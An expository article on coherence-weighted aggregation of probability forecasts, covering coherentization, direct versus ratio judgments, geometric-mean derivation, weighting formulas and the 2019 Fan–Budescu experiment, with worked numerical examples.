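# Weighting forecasters by coherence: David Budescu's work with Fan, Mandel and Himmelstein

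## Coherence, accuracy and the repair of inconsistent probabilities

A group forecast combines several people's probabilities for the same event into one number, usually their mean. Some of those people will contradict themselves, for example by putting the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% and the chance of a dry day at 50%. Coherence weighting is a proposal to measure how badly each person's probabilities clash and give more weight to the people whose probabilities clash least.

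The psychologist David Budescu of Fordham University tested the proposal with Yuyu Fan, a data scientist at the investment firm AllianceBernstein, David Mandel of Defence Research and Development Canada, and Mark Himmelstein, also at Fordham. In *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, Fan, Budescu and colleagues (2019) tried it on probabilities that people stated outright and on probabilities calculated from ratio judgments, which are statements of how many times as likely one outcome is as another. In this field, a "judge" is anyone who gives a probability, whether about the future or a settled fact.

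### Coherent is not the same as right

A judge's probabilities are coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. No probability can be negative, the probabilities of a full list of mutually exclusive possibilities must sum to 1, and the probability of "A or B", where A and B exclude each other, must equal the probability of A plus the probability of B. Accuracy, by contrast, is closeness to what happened or to a known true value. Like much of the literature, Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) call it correspondence in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*.

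Checking coherence doesn't require knowing the outcome. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are coherent exactly when nobody can make a guaranteed profit by betting against them. The rain forecaster above fails this test. A seller could charge this forecaster 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 50 cents for another that pays $1 if it stays dry. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out $1 whatever the weather.

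A forecaster can pass the coherence test and still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give the extreme case of a forecaster who is perfectly coherent but certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150%. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, discuss a more ordinary case, a general-knowledge question about who first set foot on the moon. A judge who is sure that it was Buzz Aldrin gives a probability of 0 to Neil Armstrong, 1 to Aldrin and 1 to "Armstrong or Aldrin". These probabilities add up correctly, even though Armstrong was first.

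Whether a judge's answers are coherent depends on which questions were asked. A judge who gives 50% to both "Armstrong was first on the moon" and "Armstrong was not first on the moon" is coherent, because the answers sum to 100%, but may have no idea who Armstrong was. Answers like these have misled coherence weighting in real data. If the same judge gives 50% each to "Armstrong was first", "Aldrin was first" and "Armstrong or Aldrin was first", the answers are incoherent, because the third probability should equal the sum of the first two.

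Coherence may indicate accuracy because correct answers cannot contradict each other. A judge who knows all the answers will be coherent even without having heard of probability theory, and a set of probabilities that contradicts itself must contain an error. Logic alone doesn't determine how large that error is. A judge who gives 95% to "Armstrong was first on the moon" and 10% to its negation is incoherent, but is still far closer to the truth than a coherent judge who believes Aldrin was first, so whether incoherent judges tend to be less accurate is an empirical question.

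Researchers use two measures of forecast accuracy. Both code an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and that 1 or 0, and the mean absolute error is the average absolute difference. Lower scores are better on both.

The choice between squared and absolute error affects whether judges have an incentive to report what they believe. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, consider a judge who believes an event has probability 0.6. Reporting 0.6 gives an expected squared error of 0.24, and exaggerating to 0.65 raises it to 0.2425. Under absolute error, the same exaggeration lowers the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47, and reporting certainty lowers it to 0.40. A scoring rule is called proper if judges minimize their expected penalty by reporting their true beliefs. Squared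 error is proper and absolute error isn't. Collins and colleagues still use absolute error, arguing that no scoring rule is the correct one and that the choice depends on whether a decision maker wants large mistakes to be penalized disproportionately more than small ones.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Coherence weighting has to improve on the simple average of the judges' probabilities, which counts each judge equally and is surprisingly hard to outperform.

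Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose that two judges give 0.4 and 0.8 to an event that then happens. Their squared errors are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20, while their mean forecast, 0.6, has a squared error of 0.16. This reduction always equals the variance of the judges' forecasts, so averaging helps most when judges disagree most. Averaging does not reduce absolute error here, because the judges' errors of 0.6 and 0.2 average 0.4, and the mean forecast is also off by 0.4. Collins and colleagues point out that this holds for every yes-or-no question, because the true value is 0 or 1 and forecasts cannot fall on both sides of it. Averaging can therefore show a large advantage in Brier scores and none in mean absolute error on the same data.

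Equal weights also need no estimating. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, review more than fifty years of work, mostly on statistical forecasts of economic and business data, and find near-unanimous agreement that simple combinations are hard to beat. In the M4 forecasting competition, an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series. Weights that reflect each forecaster's quality should win in theory, given enough data, but people have to estimate them from limited records, and the estimation error tends to cancel the gain. Forecasters call this the forecast combination puzzle. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) offers a related explanation, that variability in the component forecasts can easily swamp the difference the weights make.

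The simple average can still be beaten. It works best when errors fall on opposite sides of the truth and cancel, but forecasters who rely on the same information tend to err in the same direction. Wang and colleagues also note that bad forecasts in the pool make the average less accurate. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) treat a crowd as wise to the extent that its expected error is smaller than an individual's. They show that a simple average can fail this test when the individual used for comparison is not picked uniformly at random. They also show that some rule for combining the judges, fixed in advance, always passes it, though knowing that such a rule exists does not by itself tell us what the rule is.

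To find one, an aggregator needs some way of telling judges apart. Collins, Mandel and Budescu (2023), in *Performance-Weighted Aggregation*, a review chapter, set out three:

- Past performance on similar tasks. Budescu and Chen did this in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (2015). They measured how much each of 1,233 judges contributed to the accuracy of the group on almost 200 current events, and built their weights from the judges who contributed positively. The result beat unweighted averaging.
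- Performance on closely related tasks, for instance a short test on questions whose answers the aggregator already has.
- Coherence.

The first two methods require someone to keep records and wait for events to resolve, or require the judges to answer extra questions. Coherence weighting needs only two or more logically related probabilities from each judge, and an aggregator can compute the weights on the day the forecasts come in. That is most of its practical appeal. It is also the reason for doubt, since the aggregator is rewarding coherence and hoping that more coherent judges are also more accurate.

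### Finding the nearest coherent set

Apart from the question of how much to trust them, incoherent judges are a problem because averaging their probabilities usually produces a group forecast that is incoherent too. In *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), Predd's group described the simple average as justifiably popular but noted that it relies on judges being coherent and answering every question, which real judges often fail to do.

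Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, compared repairing incoherent probabilities to surveying. A surveyor's measured angles and distances never quite agree with plane geometry, so the surveyor adjusts them until they do, and the adjusted figures are better than the raw ones. Probabilities can be adjusted in the same way to fit the laws of probability. In one of their examples of incoherence, one author assessed the probabilities that another would die of heart failure, cancer, other disease or unnatural causes, and these summed to 0.95 instead of 1.

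Coherentization does this by replacing a judge's probabilities with the nearest coherent set. "Nearest" means ordinary straight-line distance, and that distance doubles as the judge's incoherence score. If $p_1,\dots,p_n$ are the stated probabilities and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ the repaired ones, the score is

$$\iota=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2}$$

and it is zero for a coherent judge. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, prove for a broad family of distances, this one included, that there is only one nearest coherent set, so the repair leaves nothing to the aggregator's discretion once the distance is fixed.

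Suppose A and B are mutually exclusive, and a judge says P(A) = 0.5, P(B) = 0.4 and P(A or B) = 0.6. The first two sum to 0.9, which is 0.3 more than the third. The repair with the smallest total squared change splits this gap equally, lowering A and B by 0.1 each and raising "A or B" by 0.1. The repaired probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7, and the incoherence score is $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.1^2+0.1^2}=\sqrt{0.03}\approx 0.173$.

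The correction is also shared equally across a full list of exclusive possibilities. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, give the example of a judge who assigns 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to four hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. The total is 1.2, so each probability drops by 0.05, and the score is 0.10.

A different distance would give a different repair. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, imagines an expert who gives 0.5 to a claim and 0.1 to its negation. Minimising straight-line distance adds 0.2 to each, giving 0.7 and 0.3. Minimising a distance from information theory multiplies both by the same factor, giving 0.83 and 0.17, a bolder forecast. Pettigrew shows that straight-line distance has the advantage of fitting with ordinary averaging. For a full list of exclusive possibilities, repairing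 every judge and then averaging gives the same answer as averaging first and repairing the result, provided the repair doesn't push any probability below 0. This holds for any fixed weights, so repair by itself doesn't favour good judges over bad ones, and if counting coherent judges more improves a forecast, the improvement has to come from the weights.

### What the repair guarantees

Coherentization is attractive because it cannot increase a forecaster's total squared error, whatever the outcome. In the worked example, that total is the sum of the squared errors on all three probabilities.

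| What happens | Stated: 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 | Repaired: 0.4, 0.3, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.57 | 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.54 |
| B | 0.25 + 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.77 | 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.74 |
| Neither | 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.77 | 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.74 |

The total falls by 0.03 in every row, and 0.03 is the square of the incoherence score.

Geometry explains why coherentization lowers the squared error. The three probabilities, for A, B and "A or B", are the coordinates of a point in space. The possible outcomes are also points, with (1, 0, 1) if A happens, (0, 1, 1) if B happens and (0, 0, 0) if neither does. The coherent sets are the weighted averages of these three points, so they form a flat triangle with the outcomes at its corners. The judge's point (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) lies off the triangle, and coherentization moves it onto the triangle at a right angle. Summed squared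 error is the squared distance from a forecast to the corner for the outcome that occurs, so Pythagoras' theorem applies. If A happens, the judge's original error of 0.57 equals the squared distance the point moved, 0.03, plus the error of the coherentized forecast, 0.54.

Sometimes the foot of the perpendicular misses the triangle. A judge who says 0.9, 0.8 and 1 would need a probability above 1 for "A or B", so the nearest coherent set lies on the triangle's edge, at 0.55, 0.45 and 1. The squared score is 0.245. The total error then falls by 0.245 if A or B happens and by 0.945 if neither does. Hess and Levine state the general rule, which is that the penalty falls by at least the measured incoherence whatever happens. It rests on the theorem that Predd and colleagues prove: for any proper scoring rule, every incoherent set has a coherent rival that does better in all circumstances, and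 no coherent set has such a rival. (Each rule needs its own matching distance. The straight-line one belongs to squared error.)

The guarantee fails for absolute error, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose a judge gives 0.2 to each of three possibilities, one of which must happen. The repair raises each to one third. Whichever possibility comes true, summed squared error falls from 0.72 to about 0.67, but summed absolute error rises from 1.2 to about 1.33.

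Repair has still often lowered absolute error with real judges. Mandel and colleagues asked 50 British intelligence analysts how likely it was that a detained person belonged to each of four tribes, and compared their answers with the probabilities that Bayes' theorem gives. Each analyst's four probabilities should have summed to 1, but the sums averaged 1.54 in one group and 1.77 in the other. Coherentization cut the mean absolute error by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. This large gain shows little about the analysts' knowledge, because judges whose totals are far too high will look more accurate once the totals are lowered. When Mandel and colleagues ran random numbers through the same procedure, the error fell by about the same proportion, from 0.33 to 0.21.

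The guarantee also applies only to the total error across the set. In the worked example, the repair moves the forecast for A from 0.5 to 0.4. If A happens, the squared error on that forecast rises from 0.25 to 0.36, and the total falls because the errors on B and "A or B" each drop by 0.07. For someone who cares only about A, the repair helps on average only if the real chance of A is below 0.45, halfway between the old and new forecasts, which cannot be determined from the judge's inconsistency.

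## Direct and ratio judgments of probability

A judge's coherence depends on both the form and the content of the questions. In a direct judgment, the judge gives the probability of an event, such as a 60% chance of rain. In a ratio judgment, the judge says how many times more likely one event is than another, for example that rain is three times more likely than snow, and the aggregator works out the probabilities afterwards. Much of the evidence on ratio judgments before the 2019 experiment comes from Budescu's work with Han-Hui Por, who, like Fan, tested the method in a doctoral dissertation at Fordham.

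### Are relative questions easier?

*Decision making under partial probability information using pair-wise comparisons* (1999) argues that decision makers who struggle to give even a range for each probability may still be able to compare probabilities. For example, someone who can't put a figure on the chance of snow may be fairly sure that rain is about three times as likely. A comparison also involves only two outcomes, whereas a judge who gives direct probabilities for five outcomes has to keep track of their total. Fan (2019), in *Estimating Subjective Probabilities of Bounded Continuous Distributions*, calls relative judgments easier and more natural, and hypothesizes that they are less prone to biases such as anchoring, in which an estimate stays too close to the number a judge started with.

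*Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) gives reasons for doubt. Ordinary comparisons of probability also break the basic rules. In the best-known example, from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read a description of a politically active woman and judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The paper also suggests that comparisons may be robust only because small fluctuations in a judge's opinion rarely change the answer. A judge whose estimate of the chance of rain wavers between 50% and 60% will still say that rain is more likely than snow. Ratio judgments are much less protected from such fluctuations. If the estimate for snow stays at 20%, the ratio moves between 2.5 and 3.

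*The Probabilities of Unique Events* reports an experiment in which participants estimated the probabilities of events and their combinations, either in words or in numbers. Their numerical estimates violated the laws of probability on 68% of judgments, and their verbal estimates on only 34%. The paper had predicted such a gap because the verbal scale is coarser. A coarser scale can therefore reduce the number of contradictions without improving the underlying opinions.

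Ratio judgments also take more questions. Comparing every pair among $n$ outcomes takes $n(n-1)/2$ questions, which is three for three outcomes, six for four, and 45 for ten. Direct elicitation takes only ten questions for ten outcomes. An aggregator could manage with $n-1$ ratios if they link all the outcomes, but then each probability depends on a single chain of answers, and no answer can contradict another. The extra questions let the aggregator average answers and catch mistakes.

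The answer scale also affects which probabilities a judge can express. Thomas Saaty, who popularized pairwise comparison as a decision-making tool, recommended whole numbers from 1 to 9 and their reciprocals. With two outcomes, that scale cannot produce a probability above 90%. Budescu, Zwick and Rapoport (1986), in *A Comparison of the Analytic Hierarchy Process and the Geometric Mean Procedure*, discuss an alternative in which the judge divides 100 units between two outcomes, so that a 90:10 split means a ratio of 9. This allows ratios up to 99, but the ratio is sensitive to small changes near the ends of the scale. Moving one unit, from 98:2 to 99:1, roughly doubles the ratio from 49 to 99. Neither scale lets a judge say that an outcome is impossible.

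### From ratios to probabilities

Suppose exactly one of three outcomes will happen. A judge says that outcome 1 is twice as likely as outcome 2, outcome 2 is three times as likely as outcome 3, and outcome 1 is four times as likely as outcome 3. The aggregator enters these ratios in a matrix, with 1 in each cell that compares an outcome with itself. The remaining cells hold the reciprocals of the judge's ratios, so the cell comparing outcome 2 with outcome 1 holds 1/2.

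| | Relative to 1 | Relative to 2 | Relative to 3 | Geometric mean | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.56 |
| Outcome 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 0.32 |
| Outcome 3 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

The geometric mean of $n$ numbers is the $n$th root of their product. The products of the three rows are 8, 1.5 and 1/12, and their cube roots are 2, about 1.14 and about 0.44. These sum to about 3.58, and dividing each by that sum gives 0.56, 0.32 and 0.12.

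To see why this works, take a judge whose ratios all come from one set of probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$. Row $i$ then contains $p_i/p_1,\ p_i/p_2,\dots,p_i/p_n$, and its geometric mean is

$$\left(\prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^{1/n}=\frac{p_i}{G}$$

where $G$ is the geometric mean of all the probabilities. Every row has the same $G$, so dividing by the sum removes it and leaves $p_i$. An ordinary average would treat ratios unevenly. "Twice as likely" and "half as likely" ought to cancel out to 1, and their geometric mean is 1, but their ordinary average is 1.25.

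The last step needs a full list of mutually exclusive outcomes because ratios alone determine probabilities only up to a common multiple. Two faults in a machine might have chances of 40% and 20%, or of 4% and 2%, and the ratio is 2 either way. *Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks* (2019) uses geometric means to turn verbal comparisons into event probabilities, and resolves this ambiguity with a reference event. In its illustration, the reference event has an expected probability of 0.5, and the comparisons place a second event's expected probability between 0.05 and 0.95.

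Saaty's method is an older alternative to the geometric mean. It relies on the fact that multiplying a consistent matrix by the true probabilities returns the same probabilities, each $n$ times as large. A set of numbers that a matrix only rescales is called an eigenvector, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. When the ratios conflict, Saaty's method uses the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue as its estimate. Yager (1979), in *An eigenvalue method of obtaining subjective probabilities*, applied eigenvalues to the kind of problem discussed here. Crawford and Williams (1985), in *The Analysis of Subjective Judgment Matrices*, argued that the geometric mean is easier to compute and statistically preferable.

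The two methods agree for three outcomes, as Budescu, Zwick and Rapoport note, so Saaty's method would also give 0.56, 0.32 and 0.12 in the example. With four or more outcomes, they can disagree whenever the ratios conflict. Saaty's method can then give different probabilities if the judge is asked "how many times less likely?" instead of "how many times more likely?", even if the answers are exact reciprocals. The geometric mean gives the same probabilities either way.

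Budescu, Zwick and Rapoport also report simulations in which Williams and Crawford started from known values, multiplied the true ratios by random errors and checked which method came closer to the truth. With tiny errors, each method came closer about half the time. With the largest errors and ten items to scale, the geometric mean came closer in 71% of cases when the errors followed a lognormal distribution. This distribution may have favored the geometric mean, which is the maximum likelihood estimate for lognormal errors, but with errors drawn from a different distribution it came closer in 92% of cases.

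### Conflicting ratios and totals that always fit

The judge in the example is inconsistent. If outcome 1 is twice as likely as outcome 2, and outcome 2 is three times as likely as outcome 3, then outcome 1 should be six times as likely as outcome 3, but the judge said four. The derived probabilities don't show this inconsistency, because the aggregator divided by the total, which makes any set of answers sum to 1.

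The geometric mean resolves the conflict much as coherentization does. The product of 2 and 3 is 1.5 times 4, and the method spreads that factor equally over the three answers. It divides the 2 and the 3 by 1.145, the cube root of 1.5, and multiplies the 4 by the same number. The new ratios are about 1.75, 2.62 and 4.58, and the first two now multiply to give the third. Coherentization also spreads a gap equally, but by adding and subtracting instead of multiplying and dividing. Both methods make the smallest possible total squared change, which the geometric mean measures in logarithms.

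The size of this adjustment gives a measure of how badly the ratios conflict. Williams and Crawford proposed

$$S^2=\frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[\ln r_{ij}-\ln\frac{g_i}{g_j}\right]^2$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the judge's ratio of outcome $i$ to outcome $j$ and $g_i$ is the geometric mean of row $i$. It is zero when all the ratios agree, and about 0.055 in the example.

To find out what counts as a large value of $S^2$, Budescu, Zwick and Rapoport filled thousands of matrices with random ratios. With four outcomes and Saaty's scale, $S^2$ averaged about 2.6, and only 5% of the matrices scored below 0.35. They also tested Saaty's index of inconsistency, for which he had suggested a fixed cut-off of 0.1. More than 5% of the random four-outcome matrices would meet that cut-off. With twelve outcomes, 99% of random matrices scored above 1 on the index, so the same cut-off is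 far stricter when there are many outcomes.

Researchers disagree about what conflicting ratios mean. *Geometric mean-based pairwise comparison method with the reference values* (2026) treats them as statistical error. *Preference Analysis Using Random Spanning Trees* (2021) uses the same 2, 3 and 4 in an example about preferences, and argues that a person who gives such answers may hold several valid perspectives at once. Any two of the three ratios determine all the probabilities. The 2 and the 3 put outcome 1 at 0.60, the 2 and the 4 put it at 0.57, and the 3 and the 4 put it at 0.50. An aggregator who reports only 0.56 discards that spread, which may reflect how unsure the judge is.

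Direct and ratio judgments fail different tests of coherence, which is a problem for coherence weighting. A judge who directly gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 to the three outcomes has a total of 1.2, but the ratios between those numbers (1.5, 2 and 3) agree, as ratios calculated from a single set of numbers always do. Ratio judgments can conflict with one another, but the probabilities derived from them always sum to 1. If an aggregator checked only the totals, every ratio judge, even one who answered at random, would get an incoherence score of zero and the same weight. Collins and colleagues point out more generally that coherence weighting is less effective when the way of asking makes coherence trivial, and they list pairwise estimates among the methods that can reduce incoherence.

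Weighting ratio judges by $S^2$ would distinguish between them, but it wouldn't make the two methods comparable, because $S^2$ is calculated from differences between logarithms of ratios and the incoherence score is a distance between probabilities. A fair comparison needs a rule that both kinds of judge can break. Suppose a judge compares dry weather, rain and snow in one set of ratio questions, and dry with wet weather in another. Each set yields probabilities that sum to 1, but the probability of wet weather from the second set may not equal the total for rain and snow from the first, and a direct judge can make the same mistake.

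### Evidence that ratios help

The first tests concerned joint events, or combinations of two things that may or may not happen. People find these hard to judge directly. Participants in *The Probabilities of Unique Events* tended to estimate the chance of both events by averaging their separate probabilities. For chances of 80% and 20%, averaging gives 50%, although the chance of both events cannot exceed 20%.

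Por and Budescu (2017), in *Eliciting subjective probabilities through pair-wise comparisons*, instead asked people for the ratios between the combinations' probabilities. Two yes-or-no events produce four exclusive combinations, such as a sunny day with a stock market gain or a sunny day without one, so comparing every pair takes six judgments. In the first study, the same people judged real combinations like these both directly and by comparing pairs. In the second, participants learned the distribution of hypothetical pairs of events and then gave both kinds of estimate, which could be checked against that distribution. Por and Budescu found the ratio estimates significantly more accurate in both studies.

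Por's 2013 dissertation, *Improving the assessment of subjective probabilities of joint and conditional events*, reports four studies, three on real events and one on hypothetical ones. Direct judgments were generally the least internally consistent and the least accurate. Only the third and fourth studies included ratio judgments. The other alternatives were "indirect" and "scaled" estimates, which Por derived by combining the direct judgments, so some of the improvement did not require ratio questions. The third and fourth studies, one on real and one on hypothetical events, also match the 2017 article in design and may well report the same data, so it would be rash to count the two works as independent confirmations.

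Two of Por's findings are relevant to why ratios might help. People with low numeracy were more accurate with pairwise comparisons than with direct judgments, as one would expect if percentages were part of the difficulty. In the fourth study, more people chose to review their answers when judging directly than when comparing pairs, but the extra attention didn't make them more accurate.

Some of the advantage of ratio judgments may come from the fact that the probabilities derived from them always have the right total. Correcting the totals was enough to make the British intelligence analysts more accurate. Comparing ratio estimates with raw direct judgments therefore mixes the effect of asking differently with the effect of making the numbers add up. To isolate the effect of asking differently, an experimenter has to compare the ratio estimates with direct judgments that have already been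 coherentized.

Fan extended the method to continuous quantities, such as tomorrow's highest temperature, by dividing the range into bins and having judges compare every pair of bins. When people instead estimate each bin's probability directly, their answers tend to depend on where the boundaries fall. If the bins are below 10°C, 10 to 20°C and above 20°C, people lean towards giving each a third. If the experimenter splits the top bin in two, they lean towards giving each of the four bins a quarter, which raises the total probability they assign to temperatures above 20°C.

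Fan ran a simulation to find good ways of choosing the bins, then two experiments that compared ratio judgments with direct ones under various divisions of the range. The ratio estimates were more accurate, highly consistent and less sensitive to the choice of bins. The lower sensitivity is harder to attribute to arithmetic, because a judge whose totals are forced to 1 can still spread probability evenly over however many bins there are. In the 2019 experiment, however, Fan and colleagues found about as much overconfidence with ratio judgments as with direct ones. Participants in the dissertation's experiments rated the ratio procedure favorably, despite the many comparisons it required.

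## How coherence becomes a weight, and what the 2019 experiment found

An average of coherentized probabilities still counts every judge equally. Coherence weighting instead bases each judge's weight on their incoherence score. Researchers had been trying versions of this for about a decade when Fan and colleagues combined it with ratio judgments.

### The first coherence weights

The early work dealt with large pools of judges who skip questions, which can make the average incoherent even when every judge is coherent. Suppose one judge gives rain 0.7 and a dry day 0.3, and a second gives rain 0.5 but skips the dry-day question. The averages are 0.6 and 0.3, which sum to 0.9. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* describes this weakness and an alternative, which is to find the coherent set of probabilities closest to all the judges' estimates. Here that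 set is about 0.63 for rain and 0.37 for a dry day, because the first judge's 0.3 for a dry day counts as a second estimate of 0.7 for rain. If every judge is coherent and answers every question, the procedure gives the simple average.

In *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, Predd's group tried this approach on real forecasts and found it competitive with other methods. Collins and colleagues say the same work showed that coherence weighting made group forecasts of sports and economic events more accurate.

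To add weights, the aggregator multiplies each judge's squared distance from the final answer by that judge's weight, which pulls the answer towards the judges with the largest weights. *Aggregating disparate judgments using a coherence penalty* (2009) sets the weights by penalizing incoherence and justifies favoring coherent judges. It also includes a version of the method that updates the weights as it runs.

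The largest early test came from Princeton. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011) used nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from roughly 16,000 judges, about 30 each. Election forecasts can be incoherent in many ways. A judge is incoherent, for instance, if they give a candidate a higher probability of winning both Ohio and Florida than of winning Florida.

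Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues found that their weighted method produced significantly more accurate forecasts than unweighted versions of the same repair procedure. This is a better test of the weights than a comparison with raw averages, because both sets of forecasts were repaired and only the weights differed. But they based the weights on two measures of credibility, coherence and how far a judge strayed from the consensus. The second has nothing to do with logic and would count against a lone judge who happened to be right.

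### Three formulas

An aggregator also has to decide how quickly a judge's weight should fall as the incoherence score rises. Collins and colleagues say there is no consensus on the best formula and list three from earlier studies. The exponential formula comes from the Princeton election study. Christopher Karvetski, Mandel and two co-authors used the standardized linear difference in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013). The rank formula comes from the 2019 experiment.

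| Formula | Weight of judge $j$ |
|---|---|
| Exponential | $w_j=e^{-\beta\iota_j}$ |
| Standardized linear difference | $w_j=\left(\dfrac{\iota_{\max}-\iota_j}{\iota_{\max}}\right)^{\beta}$ |
| Rank | $w_j=\left(\dfrac{1}{\mathrm{rank}_j}\right)^{\beta}$ |

Here $\iota_j$ is the judge's incoherence score, $\iota_{\max}$ is the highest score in the group, and the most coherent judge has rank 1. The group forecast is then the weighted average of the judges' coherentized forecasts $y_j$:

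$$\bar y=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,y_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the formula penalizes incoherence. At $\beta=0$ every weight is 1 (counting $0^0$ as 1 in the linear formula), and the result is the simple average. As $\beta$ grows, the group forecast approaches that of the most coherent judge. Fan and colleagues' original rank weight was one divided by the rank, which corresponds to $\beta=1$. Collins and colleagues added the exponent to vary all three formulas in the same way.

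Suppose three judges have incoherence scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and coherentized forecasts of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. With $\beta=1$ the formulas give the following results.

| | Share of judge 1 | Share of judge 2 | Share of judge 3 | Group forecast | Squared error if the event happens | Squared error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.567 | 0.188 | 0.321 |
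| Exponential | 38% | 34% | 28% | 0.592 | 0.167 | 0.350 |
| Rank | 55% | 27% | 18% | 0.655 | 0.119 | 0.428 |
| Linear | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.720 | 0.078 | 0.518 |

All three formulas raise the forecast because the most coherent judge thinks the event is likely. Weighting therefore helps in this example only if the event happens. If it doesn't, the simple average has the lowest error, and the linear formula, which helps most when the event happens, has the highest. The aggregator can't tell from the incoherence scores which case will arise. Over many questions, weighting improves accuracy only if the more coherent judges' forecasts tend to be closer to the outcome.

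Raising $\beta$ to 10 lifts the exponential forecast to 0.731 and the other two to about 0.80, because the first judge now has nearly all the weight in those two.

Unlike the rank and linear formulas, the exponential formula depends on the absolute size of the incoherence scores. If every score in the example were ten times smaller (0, 0.01 and 0.03), the rank and linear forecasts would stay at 0.655 and 0.720, but the exponential forecast would fall to 0.569, almost the simple average. This seems sensible when tiny differences are just rounding, but it also means that a given $\beta$ reduces weights more when judges answer more questions, since the score adds up squared changes over the whole set. The penalty can also be quite mild. For a set consisting of A, B and "A or B", the worst possible answers are 1, 1 and 0, with a score of about 1.15. At $\beta=1$, a judge who gave those answers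 would still have almost a third of the weight of a perfectly coherent judge.

The linear formula always gives the least coherent judge a weight of zero, however small that judge's errors are. With two judges of unequal coherence, the group forecast is just the more coherent judge's forecast. Oddly, a judge's weight also depends on who else is in the group. If a fourth judge with a score of 0.9 joins the three in the example, the third judge's weight rises from zero to two thirds, and the group forecast drops from 0.720 to 0.600. This happens whatever the newcomer forecasts, because the newcomer gets no weight.

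The rank formula gives the second-place judge half the weight of the first-place judge, however small or large the gap between them. Tied judges each get the average of the ranks they occupy, so three judges tied for first all get rank 2 and a weight of one half, while the next judge, at rank 4, gets a quarter.

Rank weights also concentrate influence heavily in a few judges. In a group of 100 with no ties, the ten most coherent judges hold 56% of the total weight. If all the judges made independent errors of the same typical size, the weighted forecast would be about as noisy as a simple average of 16 people. The weighted forecast will beat a simple average of all 100 only if the top-ranked judges are better than the rest by enough to offset this extra noise, which is a version of the forecast combination puzzle.

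### The 2019 experiment

Fan and colleagues collected both direct and ratio judgments, then examined what coherentization and several forms of coherence weighting did to accuracy under each method. The "calibration" items were the questions that served to set the weights, and Fan and colleagues also tried those weights on unrelated "test" items. (Forecasters normally use "calibration" for the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. It has no such meaning here.)

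Some of the questions were forecasts and others concerned events with known distributions. The number of heads in four coin tosses would be a simple example of the second kind, since anyone can calculate the right probabilities. Known distributions are useful because a single outcome is a noisy guide to who judged well. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and one judge says 0.7 while another says 0.5. The first judge is more accurate but gets the worse Brier score if the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. When the true distribution is known, the experimenter can compare both judgments with 0.7 directly, so luck doesn't affect the comparison. Forecasts are worth including because they are what most users of the method care about.

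Coherentization improved accuracy in every comparison. The Pythagorean argument guarantees this for total squared error. It also applies when the true values come from a known distribution, because those values are themselves a coherent set, and moving a judge's estimates to the nearest coherent set brings them closer to every coherent set. Suppose the true values for A, B and "A or B" are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75. For the judge who gave 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, the repair to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7 moves the estimate for A away from its true value, but the total squared error still falls from 0.045 to 0.015.

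How much judges gain has to be measured, because it depends on how incoherent they were to begin with. Any improvement in absolute error, or in a single probability from the set, also has to be measured. Ratio judges have less incoherence to correct, because their derived probabilities can be inconsistent only across sets of questions.

### Were coherent judges more accurate?

Fan and colleagues found that judges' coherence was related to their accuracy. Coherence weighting depends on this relation, which no theorem guarantees. Studies by George Wright and colleagues in the 1980s and 1990s had found no consistent correlation between the two. Collins and colleagues think those studies were too small to detect one and that their measures didn't match. Wright's accuracy measure added up errors in both directions, while the coherence measure let them cancel, so a judge whose probabilities added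 up to 1.2 on one question and 0.8 on the next could look perfectly coherent on average.

However, part of any such correlation is arithmetic. Since repair always lowers total squared error, a judge who states an incoherent set of probabilities will always score worse than one who states the repaired version. Incoherence would therefore correlate with the error of the *stated* probabilities even if coherent judges knew no more than the others. An aggregator needs coherence to predict the error that remains after repair. For this reason, Collins and colleagues apply their weights only to coherentized probabilities, so that any improvement comes from favoring better judges and not from correcting the numbers.

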